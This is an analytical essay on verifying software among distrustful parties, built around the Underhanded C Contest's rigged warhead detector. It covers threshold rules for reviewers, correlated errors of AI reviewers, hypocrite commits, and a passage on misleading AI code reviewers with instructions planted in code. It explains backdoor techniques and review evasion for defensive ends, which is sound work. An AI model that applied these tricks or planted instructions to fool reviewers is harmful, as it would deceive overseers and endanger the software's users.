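# Verifying software when no single reviewer can be trusted

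## What has to be trusted when software is reviewed

When parties that distrust one another depend on the same software, each needs a way to find out what the software does without taking anyone's word for it. Ordinary code review does not provide this, because it assumes that the programmer and the reader are on the same side. Among rivals, the *owner* (the party whose program, device or AI model the others want to check) may have hidden something, and a *reviewer* (a party that does the checking) may also be dishonest. Methods for handling this come mostly from cryptography, arms control and the security of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read). Researchers now want to use them on AI systems too.

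### A detector that two states must share

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest posed a small version of the problem. Entrants write code in the programming language C that looks correct but secretly misbehaves. That year the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear, chemical and biological threats. In the contest's scenario, two fictional countries, Alice and Bob for short, have agreed to disarm. Before a country destroys a warhead, inspectors must confirm that it contains real fissile material, such as plutonium. They could check this from the warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, a count of the radiation arriving at each energy, but neither country will let them see it because it would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The countries therefore agree on a detector with an "information barrier", software that compares the scan with a reference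 pattern and reveals only a yes or a no.

The comparison happens in one function, match(), which receives the test spectrum, the reference spectrum, their length and a threshold for how closely they must agree. The contest let entrants choose the formula. A simple one adds up the squared differences between the two spectra. In a toy example with four numbers, the reference reads 10, 80, 15, 60. A real warhead, measured with some noise, might read 11, 78, 16, 61, which gives a total of 7. A lump of some other material might read 12, 30, 40, 20, which gives 4,729. With the threshold at 100, the detector accepts the warhead and rejects the lump.

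Entrants had to write a match() that almost always got such cases right but returned yes for a fake under some rare condition that the host country could arrange. The judges gave extra points for short, readable code and for a flaw that could pass for an honest mistake if found. The winning entry rigged such a detector in code that looks ordinary.

In the contest the host does the cheating, but the visiting country also has reasons to cheat. If its engineers helped write the software, they could make the detector store the spectrum for them to take home, or make it reject a real warhead so that the host appeared to have violated the treaty. Even without tampering, each answer can reveal up to one bit of information. If inspectors could reset the threshold between runs, they could halve the range of possible totals each time, and ten runs would narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original size, ignoring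 noise. The contest's rules allow repeated tests because calibration problems may make them necessary. Keeping the design secret therefore also depends on who sets the threshold and how often.

### What an approval covers

Suppose both countries read match() and find nothing wrong. They have approved the *source code*, the text that programmers write. A *compiler*, itself a program, translates that text into instructions that a processor can run. A source line such as "return distance < threshold" becomes a few instructions that load two numbers, compare them and produce a 1 or a 0. The resulting file is the *compiled program*, or binary, and approving the source does not amount to approving the binary. Bob's engineers may have compiled different source code, or used a compiler rigged to add instructions that the source does not contain.

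*Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway*, a December 2024 essay from the security blog Educated Guesswork, examines this gap in everyday software. Hardly anyone reviews binaries, because even experts need a very long time to work out what one does. On its way to the user, the file may pass through an engineer's own computer, a code-hosting site, a cloud server and a delivery network that keeps copies close to users, and anyone who controls one of these can alter it. A malicious vendor can also send a bad copy to one victim and good copies to everyone else, so a reviewer who inspects a good copy learns nothing about the victim's.

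The hardware must also be trusted. A device can hold the correct binary and still have a second wire that lights its "yes" lamp regardless of what the program does. Asking the device what software it holds doesn't help much, because the device computes the answer. A rigged device can keep a copy of the correct program to show inspectors while running a different one. That is why Educated Guesswork holds that nobody can meaningfully determine what a device is running without trusting the device.

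A *running system* can still be bad when its program and hardware are sound, because its behaviour also depends on settings, inputs and whatever else is in memory. In the toy example, raising the threshold from 100 to 5,000 makes the detector accept the fake without any change to the code. The contest explicitly allowed triggers in the program's environment. Automatic updates can also replace a program soon after reviewers approve it.

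A *trained model* is another case in which reviewing the source code isn't enough. If the countries replaced match() with a neural network trained on examples to recognise warheads, the source code would describe little more than a long series of multiplications and additions. The network's behaviour would depend on its weights, the numbers set by training, and nobody can yet read weights as a programmer reads source code. Two detectors with the same source code, compiler and chip could give opposite answers to the same scan because their weights differ. Approving the weights would not establish whether the installed machine uses them, or what other software handles the answer on its way to the lamp.

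Testing the finished box instead of reviewing its software would be a good way to find ordinary faults but a poor way to find a *backdoor*, a hidden function that makes a system misbehave when someone supplies a secret trigger. Suppose an operator types in a nine-digit serial number before each measurement, and for one particular number the software returns yes whatever the scan shows. There are a billion possible numbers, so a million tests, each with a different random number, have one chance in a thousand of including the right one. A host who knows the number can trigger the backdoor on the first try.

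### How reviewers fail the others

The most common failure is that an honest reviewer misses a flaw. Educated Guesswork points out that reviewers take their job seriously and read nearly every line that goes into the browsers Chrome and Firefox, yet both ship with many vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed. This is partly because the programs are so large. Firefox has tens of millions of lines, and reading it once at one line a second would take about a year. It is also because readers tend to work out what the code is meant to do and miss the place where it does something else. This happens even when the author is trying to be clear, and an author who wants to deceive reviewers can exploit it.

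A dishonest software owner may not need to write anything malicious. He can leave in an exploitable bug and use it later to take control of the program, and a reviewer who looks only for suspicious functions will miss it. The risk is acute in C, because a mistake in handling memory can let an attacker run any instructions he likes. An owner who finds a flaw he didn't intend and chooses not to fix it gets the same result, and he can say the flaw was an accident.

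A reviewer may also hide a flaw, because the owner has paid for silence or because the reviewer's own government would like to use it. A reviewer who hides a flaw and one who misses it both report that they found no problem. When the flaw comes to light years later, either can plausibly say that it was hard to see. The contest rewarded authors for the same ambiguity by giving extra points for deniable bugs. Any scheme that punishes reviewers for what they failed to report will therefore punish some honest ones.

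The opposite failure is to invent a flaw. Suppose Alice's government no longer wants the treaty. Its inspectors announce that the detector is rigged and add that secrecy forbids them to explain how. If one objection is enough to stop the process, they can stop it without proving anything. But if the others are allowed to ignore a lone objector, they will also ignore an inspector who has found a real flaw.

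Reviewers can also plant flaws. A reviewer who may only read the code has little opportunity to do this, but reviewers often propose corrections, supply the compiler or the test equipment, or handle the device itself. Each of these is a chance to insert a backdoor, and a reviewer's correction may get less scrutiny than the code it replaces.

Last, a reviewer may *leak* what he sees. A thorough review requires the same access that a thief would want. Unlike the other failures, a leak is impossible to repair. The countries can withdraw a mistaken approval or drop a false accusation, but they cannot make Alice's physicists forget the design of Bob's warhead.

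### Fingerprints, signatures and sealed choices

Nearly every scheme for dealing with these failures uses the same three cryptographic tools, and each tool does less than people tend to think.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if the file changes, and nobody can work backwards from it to the file. SHA-256, a standard way of computing a hash, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share one. So Alice and Bob can hash the binary they have both approved, and inspectors on site can hash the installed file and compare. If the hashes match, the files are the same. A match doesn't show that the file is safe, because Alice and Bob may have approved a program with a backdoor. A hash also doesn't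 keep a file secret if there are few enough possible contents to try them all. Someone who knows that a file contains only a nine-digit serial number can hash all billion candidates on an ordinary computer and find the one that matches.

A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the value came from that private key and that the file has not changed since. Bob's laboratory might sign the approved binary so that Alice's inspectors can recognise it however it reaches them. The inspectors must also know whose signature to expect. Educated Guesswork explains that desktop operating systems check that someone with a valid certificate signed a program, but leave users to notice whether it was the right signer, which they rarely do. An attacker can get a certificate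 for a few hundred dollars a year. The two countries can avoid this problem by exchanging public keys before the first inspection and rejecting anything those keys don't verify. They would still be relying on each laboratory to guard its private key, and the signature would still be valid if the program had been rigged before it was signed.

A *commitment* fixes a choice now and lets its maker reveal it later. Suppose Alice sets the detector's threshold, and Bob must not know it before the scan, because he could build a fake that falls just below it. Bob worries that Alice will choose the threshold after the scan to get the answer she wants. Alice therefore picks 100, attaches a long random number, hashes the two together and gives Bob the hash. After the scan she reveals both numbers, and Bob hashes them and checks that the result matches. The random number stops Bob from finding the threshold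 early by hashing every plausible value. Alice cannot switch to 5,000, because she cannot feasibly find a second pair of numbers with the same hash. Cryptographers call the first property *hiding* and the second *binding*. Neither ensures that the threshold is sensible, and Alice can still refuse to reveal her numbers, so the agreement has to specify what happens if she does.

### Where the trust goes

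Each of these checks requires trust in the equipment that performs it. An inspector who compares hashes relies on the laptop that computes them and on whoever supplied the laptop. Educated Guesswork describes the same problem in software that updates itself. A publisher can build an updater that accepts only versions that appear in a public record, but the user must then trust the publisher to have sent an updater that really does this. The check still protects users if an honest publisher later turns dishonest or an attacker takes over the publisher's package. On a phone, the user relies on the company that supplied the operating system, regardless of what anyone publishes about the apps. The essay concludes that the available techniques reduce how much people must trust, but that several single points of trust remain with no plausible plan for removing them.

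The sequel to *Precommitments*, an essay on the LessWrong forum about how binding promises help people cooperate, offers two useful terms for what must still be trusted. The *kernel* is the checking mechanism itself, a broader meaning than the kernel of an operating system. The *context* is everything else one has to believe for the mechanism's result to mean what one wants it to mean. In the essay's example, a child promises not to play a video game during exam week and lets a parent lock the console in a time-delay safe. The parent can inspect the safe, which is the kernel, but this can't show whether the child will play at a friend's house. The assumption that the child won't is part of the context.

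Cryptocurrency has had an expensive failure of each kind. In 2016, attackers took around $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by a program, through a bug that made the program behave in a way its designers did not intend. In 2022, the Terra currency, which was supposed to hold a value of one dollar, collapsed and wiped out some $45 billion of market value. Terra's code worked as written and would have passed a perfect code review, but the economic assumption behind it was wrong.

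For the two states, the kernel is the detector, including its compiler, chip and lamp. They can keep match() short, leave out every feature that the yes-or-no answer does not need, and have several people examine what is left. A small kernel is easier to check than a large one, but the contest showed that even a few readable lines can hide a backdoor.

The context in which the software is used is harder to verify, and the rules of the Underhanded C Contest avoid the problem by declaring the reference patterns completely trustworthy and the peaks of real fissile material essentially impossible to counterfeit. Those are fair assumptions for a programming puzzle, but in a treaty someone would have to establish that they hold. If Bob provides a dummy as the reference warhead, even a flawless detector will report a match for every similar dummy. Alice's inspectors also can't learn from the detector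 whether the object they scanned is the one Bob's technicians then take apart, or how many warheads Bob never brought out.

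## Deciding how many reviewers must be honest

Alice and Bob can limit the harm a dishonest reviewer does by appointing several reviewers and agreeing in advance how many must approve the detector. Under this *threshold rule*, the detector needs t approvals from n reviewers, of whom at most f are dishonest. It is safest to assume that nobody knows who the dishonest reviewers are and that they are in *collusion*, meaning they secretly cooperate.

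### Counting approvals

Suppose for now that honest reviewers never make mistakes. If the code contains a backdoor, only dishonest reviewers will approve it. It then gets at most f approvals, and the rule rejects it as long as t is greater than f. If the code is sound, the dishonest reviewers may withhold their approval to block it. That leaves n − f approvals, so t can be no more than n − f. Together the two conditions are

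f + 1 ≤ t ≤ n − f

and some value of t satisfies both only if n is at least 2f + 1. Guarding against one dishonest reviewer takes three reviewers, and guarding against two takes five. With five reviewers and two dishonest, t has to be exactly 3.

Alice and Bob can't meet this condition with one reviewer each. If one approval is enough, Bob's reviewer alone can pass a rigged detector, and if two are required, either reviewer can block a sound detector. Adding a third reviewer from a neutral state would help, even if both countries' reviewers are dishonest, provided they want opposite things. When t is 2, if Bob's reviewer approves everything and Alice's refuses everything, the neutral reviewer decides, but then everyone has to trust that reviewer.

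*Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims*, an essay hosted by the Nakamoto Institute, calls the same idea in business and cryptography "the principle of required conspiracy". A company has different people make the sale, deliver the goods and receive the money, so that no one can commit fraud alone. A threshold rule lets the parties choose how large the conspiracy must be.

Even honest reviewers miss flaws, though. Suppose each one misses a hidden flaw 30% of the time. That isn't pessimistic, at least for AI reviewers. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three recent AI models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed in its own code. When the models searched code that already contained a flaw, the best found 69% of 49 flaws. When they reviewed the change that had introduced the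 flaw, the best found 57% of 40.

With five reviewers, two of them dishonest, a flaw already has two of the three approvals it needs, so it gets through if one honest reviewer misses it. Each honest reviewer catches it with probability 0.7. All three catch it with probability 0.7³, or 34%, so the flaw gets through about 66% of the time. If all five reviewers were honest, at least three would have to miss it, which happens 16% of the time.

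Raising the threshold t makes the flaw less likely to get through, but it also makes sound code easier to block. At t = 4, the flaw gets through 22% of the time, and the two dishonest reviewers can block anything if they act together. At t = 5, the flaw gets through 2.7% of the time, but any single reviewer can block the detector forever without giving a reason.

### Letting one reviewer stop the release

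The countries can keep the 2.7% and remove the arbitrary veto by requiring every objection to be a *checkable objection*, one backed by evidence that every other party can test. Suppose a reviewer finds the serial number that makes match() return yes whatever the scan shows. She publishes the number, and Alice and Bob each try it on their own computers with the spectrum of a fake warhead. They don't need to know whether she is honest, because they can see the wrong answer themselves. If the code stores only a hash of a long trigger, she may not be able to find the trigger, but she can still point to the line that returns yes without comparing the spectra. Harder disputes need special methods to produce such evidence.

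Under this rule, a flaw gets through only if all three honest reviewers miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the time. The dishonest reviewers can keep quiet about the flaw, but they can't outvote someone who has proved it, and they can't prove a flaw that doesn't exist. The parties no longer need an honest majority, only one honest reviewer who is competent to find the flaw, so n only has to be f + 1.

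| Rule, with two of five reviewers dishonest | Hidden flaw gets through | Reviewers needed to block sound code |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | 66% | 3 |
| Four approvals | 22% | 2 |
| Five approvals | 2.7% | 1 |
| Any checkable objection stops release | 2.7% | No number is enough |

The last row holds only if the honest reviewer sees all of the code, has time to study it and can get her evidence to the others before they start using the detector. If secrecy rules prevent her from publishing the trigger, she can only ask the others to believe her. The parties must also agree beforehand on what counts as a flaw, for example any input for which match() returns yes even though the distance exceeds the threshold. Otherwise a dishonest reviewer can delay the treaty by repeatedly reporting real but harmless bugs. He can also submit false objections, which the others will reject but must spend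 time testing.

A majority vote can reject a correct answer that only a minority gives. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 language models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting gives a correct model no way to prove its answer to the others, whereas a reviewer who finds a flaw can prove it exists by sharing an input that triggers the flaw.

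### When honest reviewers miss the same flaw

Multiplying 0.3 by itself three times assumes that honest reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 10% of cases the flaw is of a kind that all of them overlook. To keep each reviewer's overall miss rate at 30%, each must miss about 22% of the remaining flaws. The chance that all three honest reviewers miss a flaw is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11

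So a flaw gets past the checkable-objection rule 11% of the time instead of 2.7%. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring the rate below 10%. The three-approval rule is still much worse, missing a flaw about 58% of the time.

A malicious author who knows what all the reviewers tend to overlook can make this worse by putting the flaw there every time, and the 10% then offers no protection. So it matters whether people working separately make different mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from people writing programs rather than reviewing them.

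In *multi-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The hope is that different teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student worked from the same specification of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students had instructions not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through millions of tests.

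Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so separating the students hadn't helped much.

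Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of multi-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They said the students in the experiment had worked too casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Nearly five years after their first paper, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because programs with quite different mistakes can still fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no test of whether failures were independent.

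Knight and Leveson's best reply was a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a method closely related to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, its programs did not fail independently either, which makes it hard to blame their own result on careless programming. But Cai, Lyu and Vouk later called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been one of the original critics.

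In Knight and Leveson's experiment, several programs were much more reliable than one, but far less reliable than the usual calculation predicted. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. The usual calculation assumes independent failures, which would have made the second figure about one. The experiment covered only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to others.

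Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and run code. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On the million inputs that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Voting helped too, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs had the same fault.

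### How alike language models are

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much Alice and Bob can gain by having several of them review the code for problems that humans miss. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors tended to be more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

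One can also work out how many independent reviewers a group is worth. If there are k reviewers and the average correlation between their errors is r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of their apparent errors are probably reasonable differences of opinion, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports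 that another group, with ten models and an average correlation of 0.21, was worth 3.51 independent ones.

The 10% blind spot in the five-reviewer example amounts to a correlation of 0.26 between any two honest reviewers, which lies between these two measurements. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, a flaw would get past all three honest reviewers about 15% of the time. So the example's 11% is fairly ordinary if models are as alike in reviewing code as they were on these tasks, though neither study tested whether they are.

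The closest evidence about code comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems and then simulated majority votes among the solutions. Voting among five solutions gave 44% of the improvement in reliability that it would have given if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, this fell to 24%. Using different programming languages helped a little, and changing the instructions to the model hardly helped.

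It is unclear whether models' errors will become more or less similar as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, but the stronger models in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment failed in more distinctive ways. The studies used different tasks, and neither included the most capable models of 2026.

The evidence is somewhat better for a rule based on checkable objections, since it can use whatever any one reviewer finds. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes five models that each identified some vulnerabilities the others missed. In their Airbnb tests, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also found that models from one developer were better at working out how an attacker could exploit suspicious code, while those from the other read more files and found problems that the first had overlooked.

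AI reviewers can share another weakness. *The End of Code Review* (2026) points out that an attacker can mislead a model by putting instructions in the code's text. Five reviewers who all rely on that model might then approve the same backdoor. The paper also warns that a model may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to write, so it's a bad idea to have the same model write and review the detector's code.

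### Choosing reviewers and testing whether they are independent

Reviewers can fail together because somebody controls them or because they overlook the same things. To guard against control, the parties should count organisations and governments instead of people. If Bob's government funds three of the five reviewers, it may be able to obtain three dishonest approvals with a single decision, which would defeat the three-approval rule. Even without a bribe, a laboratory that depends on Bob's contracts may not want to embarrass him. A state can also order everyone on its territory to keep quiet, so at least one reviewer should work, and keep a copy of the evidence, somewhere that neither country can give such an order.

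The reviewers should also have different interests. A detector that accepts fakes hurts Alice, and one that stores the spectrum of a real warhead hurts Bob, so each country has a reason to look for a different flaw. Even a hostile reviewer is useful when objections need proof, because he will search hard but can't stop the release unless he finds a real flaw. In a vote, he could reject sound code.

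Reviewers need to work in different ways to guard against shared blind spots. One might read the source, another might run the program on millions of unusual inputs, and a third might examine the compiled program. If they use AI models, the models should come from different developers, because giving the same model a different prompt adds very little. The parties should also avoid giving every reviewer the same detailed checklist. Knight and Leveson argued that UCLA's long specification, which prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, had made its programs nearly identical in design, and a shared checklist could similarly make reviewers work alike.

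The parties can test for shared blind spots by planting known flaws in practice code and recording which ones each reviewer misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 planted flaws. If their misses are unrelated, both should miss the same nine or so flaws (30 × 30 / 100). The 10% blind spot would raise this to about 14, which is 2.6 standard deviations above nine and so unlikely to be chance. Nogueira and colleagues used a calculation of this kind for failed tests. Detecting a smaller blind spot would take more planted flaws. Reviewers' misses may also overlap because some flaws are harder to find than others, so it helps to compare the reviewers separately on easy and hard flaws.

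Two reviewers look more suspicious if they keep giving the same wrong explanation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes how to measure this for two AI models by counting how often both give the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one is wrong. Such a comparison can reveal an undisclosed connection. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A result like this doesn't prove that one model derives from the other, but anyone who wants to count them as two reviewers should ask whether it does.

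Planted flaws are much less useful against collusion. Dishonest reviewers can report every planted flaw they find, build an excellent record and stay silent only about the one backdoor that matters. To catch them, the parties have to look at who employs and pays the reviewers, and review their record whenever a real flaw comes to light. If the same two reviewers repeatedly missed flaws that others found, and those flaws all favoured Bob, Alice would have good reason to replace them even if she couldn't prove they had cheated.

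## Reviewing source code with dishonest reviewers

A threshold rule is simplest when every reviewer reads all the code. That is possible for match(), but a working detector also needs software to read the sensor, store the reference spectrum and light the lamp, and it usually needs an operating system. Nobody can read all of that closely, so Alice and Bob have to divide it among their reviewers. A dishonest reviewer may then be the only person who reads the part with the backdoor.

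### From sealed code to tested objections

Suppose Bob's engineers wrote the detector. Bob first commits to the code by hashing every file and giving everyone the list of hashes. The list has to include the test data, the build scripts (the instructions for assembling the program) and anything else that can affect the finished program. Each reviewer hashes the files she receives and compares them with the list, so Bob can't later move a flaw from one part to another or show different reviewers different versions.

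Next, the parties divide the code into parts and assign them to reviewers at random. This keeps Bob from steering the part with the backdoor to a friend, and keeps a dishonest reviewer from volunteering for it. Neither country should control the assignment, so each can contribute a random number that it has committed to in advance. Bob also shouldn't decide where to divide the code, since he could split the backdoor across two parts.

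The reviewers then work separately. By an agreed deadline, each one writes down her findings, attaches a long random number and publishes a hash of the two together. All hashes are the same length, so nobody can tell from them who has found something. This step forces a dishonest reviewer to decide whether to report a backdoor before he knows whether anyone else has noticed it. Otherwise he could wait and report it only if someone else had, which would make him look diligent. The step also stops a lazy reviewer from copying a colleague's report, and an honest but unsure one from dropping a suspicion because a more famous reviewer saw no problem. Each reviewer should include her name in the text she hashes. Otherwise a lazy reviewer could publish a copy of a colleague's hash and, once she revealed her report, present the same text as his own.

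Once all the reviewers have submitted their hashes, they reveal their reports together. Someone may refuse, perhaps because her government has learned what she found and ordered her to keep quiet. But the others can see that she submitted a hash and won't reveal her report, and they can draw new reviewers for her parts of the code.

Finally, Alice and Bob each test every objection on their own copy of the committed code, so nobody can block the detector with an invented flaw.

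### How many reviewers each part needs

Suppose there are ten reviewers, three of them dishonest, and the parties draw two at random for each part of the code. Ten people form 45 pairs, and three of those pairs contain only dishonest reviewers. If Bob put his flaw in one part before the draw, the chance that only dishonest reviewers read that part is 3/45, or 1 in 15.

Bob's chances are much better if he can place the flaw after seeing the draw. With 20 parts and a fresh draw for each, the chance that every part gets at least one honest reviewer is (14/15)^20, or about 25%. So about 75% of the time, at least one part has no honest reviewer, and Bob can put the flaw there. He must therefore commit to the code before the draw, and any correction he submits afterwards, however small, needs newly drawn reviewers.

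Bob can get the same 75% chance without breaking the rules on timing. He plants a flaw that looks like an honest mistake in each of the 20 parts, lets the reviewers find most of them, and hopes that one survives. This works if the parties only repair what the reviewers report. They should instead treat the repaired program as new and draw reviewers again for every part. Each flaw then has to escape two draws, which happens 1 time in 225. The chance that any of the 20 survives falls to about 8.5%, and Bob would also have to explain the 18 or 19 mistakes that reviewers found in the first round.

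All this assumes that honest reviewers never miss anything. If each misses a flaw 30% of the time, independently of the others, two reviewers per part aren't enough even when Bob can't see the draw.

| Reviewers per part | Parts each reviewer reads, on average | A given part gets only dishonest reviewers | At least one of 20 parts does | A flaw in a given part gets through when honest reviewers miss 30% |
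|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6.7% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.8% | 15% | 12% |
| 4 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

With two reviewers, most of the 25% comes from honest mistakes rather than unlucky draws. With four reviewers per part and only three dishonest reviewers in total, every part always has at least one honest reader, and each person still reads fewer than half of the parts. Reviewers with shared blind spots will miss more than the last column shows.

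### Flaws that no single part contains

A reviewer can read her part perfectly and still miss a flaw that arises only when it is combined with another part. The winning entry in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest has such a flaw. Åkesson (2016) published the code in *Faking Fissile Material* and invited readers to find the trick before reading his explanation.

The program has 66 lines in three files. One of them, match.h, is a header, a file of definitions for other files to share. The code in match.c smooths the two spectra to bring out their peaks, and the code in spectral_contrast.c calculates how similar they are. Both store each spectrum as a list of numbers of a type named float_t. In match.h, Åkesson defines float_t as an eight-byte number. But spectral_contrast.c uses math.h instead, a standard system header that defines float_t as a four-byte number on most modern machines.

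match.c passes on a list of eight-byte numbers, but spectral_contrast.c treats it as a list of four-byte numbers. It reads the right quantity of numbers at half their true size, so it stops halfway through the list and ignores the right half of the spectrum. It also splits each number in the left half in two. One piece is always zero, because the counts are whole numbers below a million. The other, as Åkesson explains, is roughly proportional to the eighth root of the original. A peak 100 times as high as another therefore comes out less than twice as high, and the comparison depends almost entirely on where the peaks are.

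A cheating host can remove most of the plutonium and leave just enough to produce peaks in the right places. He then adds another radioactive material, whose peak falls in the ignored half of the spectrum, to pass a separate check that the total radiation is high enough. Åkesson tried this with 1,000 simulated fakes, each containing 10% of the real material. Many failed, but a host can pick the one that works best. One fake passes at thresholds up to 0.72, above the 0.6 recommended in the entry's innocent-looking documentation.

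Someone who reads only match.h and match.c finds eight-byte numbers throughout, while someone who reads only spectral_contrast.c finds a textbook formula applied to four-byte numbers. Even someone who reads all three files would miss the mismatch without knowing that math.h also defines float_t. Requiring every file to include the header that declares its functions would have helped Alice and Bob more than another careful reader, because the compiler would have stopped with an error at the conflicting definitions of float_t.

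Coding rules can't prevent every such flaw, so reviewers' assignments should overlap. Suppose a program has six parts and each reviewer can read three. A simple split gives parts 1, 2 and 3 to one reviewer and parts 4, 5 and 6 to another, so only six of the 15 possible pairs of parts are read by the same person. A flaw that spans two parts chosen at random then has a 60% chance of being missed, and an author who knows the split can deliberately spread a flaw across two parts that no one reviewer reads together.

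Covering all 15 pairs takes at least six assignments. Somebody has to read part 1 together with each of the other five parts. Every assignment that includes part 1 has room for only two others, so part 1 must appear in at least three assignments. The same goes for the other five parts, which makes 18 places to fill at three per assignment. Six assignments are also enough:

| Assignment | Parts |
|---|---|
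| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 6 |
| 6 | 2, 5, 6 |

With overlapping assignments, the six reviewers read 18 parts in total, whereas one person could cover every pair by reading all six parts of the program. Most pairs in the table also have only one reader, so a single dishonest reviewer can still hide a flaw. Protecting against three dishonest reviewers would require four different readers for every pair. A flaw that involves three parts may also escape, because the table covers only six of the 20 possible sets of three. Having several people read the whole program is therefore better whenever possible, with overlapping assignments kept for programs that are too large or too secret for that. Åkesson's 66 lines were short enough for every reviewer to read in full.

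### What the contest entries had in common

Scott Craver, the contest's organiser, reported in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016) that it drew over 40 entries. About a third used the same trick. In C, dividing zero by zero gives a special value called "not a number", and any comparison with that value counts as false. If the code returns no when the score is below the threshold and yes otherwise, a score that is not a number produces a yes. The judges mostly marked these entries down, because experienced C programmers are wary of any division without a check for zero.

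Other entries relied on slips that are easy to overlook. Michael Dunphy wrote code that checks for invalid data and sets a warning flag, but he left out one "&", so the warning never reaches the rest of the program. Stephen Oman's program divides each count by the length of the scan. If the host sets the clock back during the scan, the length and all the counts become negative, and a later check always passes. Gregory Stewart's program gradually uses up a reserve of memory, and after enough tests it compares only the first number in each spectrum. An inspector who ran just a few tests would find nothing wrong.

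The contest doesn't measure how often reviewers miss such flaws. The judges knew every entry contained a trick and were looking for the cleverest one. Reviewers of a real detector wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and they might have little guidance on how to look. When the Nuclear Threat Initiative announced the winner, it said there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms control verification.

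### Small corrections that complete a flaw

An outsider can also create a flaw that spans several parts by changing just one of them. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota, describes how to do this to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One common flaw occurs when a program uses memory after releasing it. The release and the later use can be in different files, and large programs contain many places where one is present and the other is missing. An attacker finds such a place and submits a small change that fixes a minor problem but also adds the missing one. Wu and Lu call this a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code).

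Wu and Lu's example is an honest mistake from the Linux kernel's history. Someone added a line that releases a device when its registration fails, which is normally good practice. But another function already released the same memory after that failure. The new line looked right to anyone who didn't have that function in mind, and the flaw stayed in Linux for five years. Wu and Lu counted more than 6,000 places in the kernel where one more piece would complete a similar flaw.

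To test the attack, the researchers sent patches (proposed changes) to Linux developers from two anonymous email addresses, without telling them it was an experiment. After the security conference IEEE S&P (2021) accepted the resulting paper, its programme committee investigated what had happened to the five patches. One was unrelated to the study, and the researchers had sent it by accident. Another was a valid correction, which the developers accepted. The other three contained flaws, and the developers rejected them all, though not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws.

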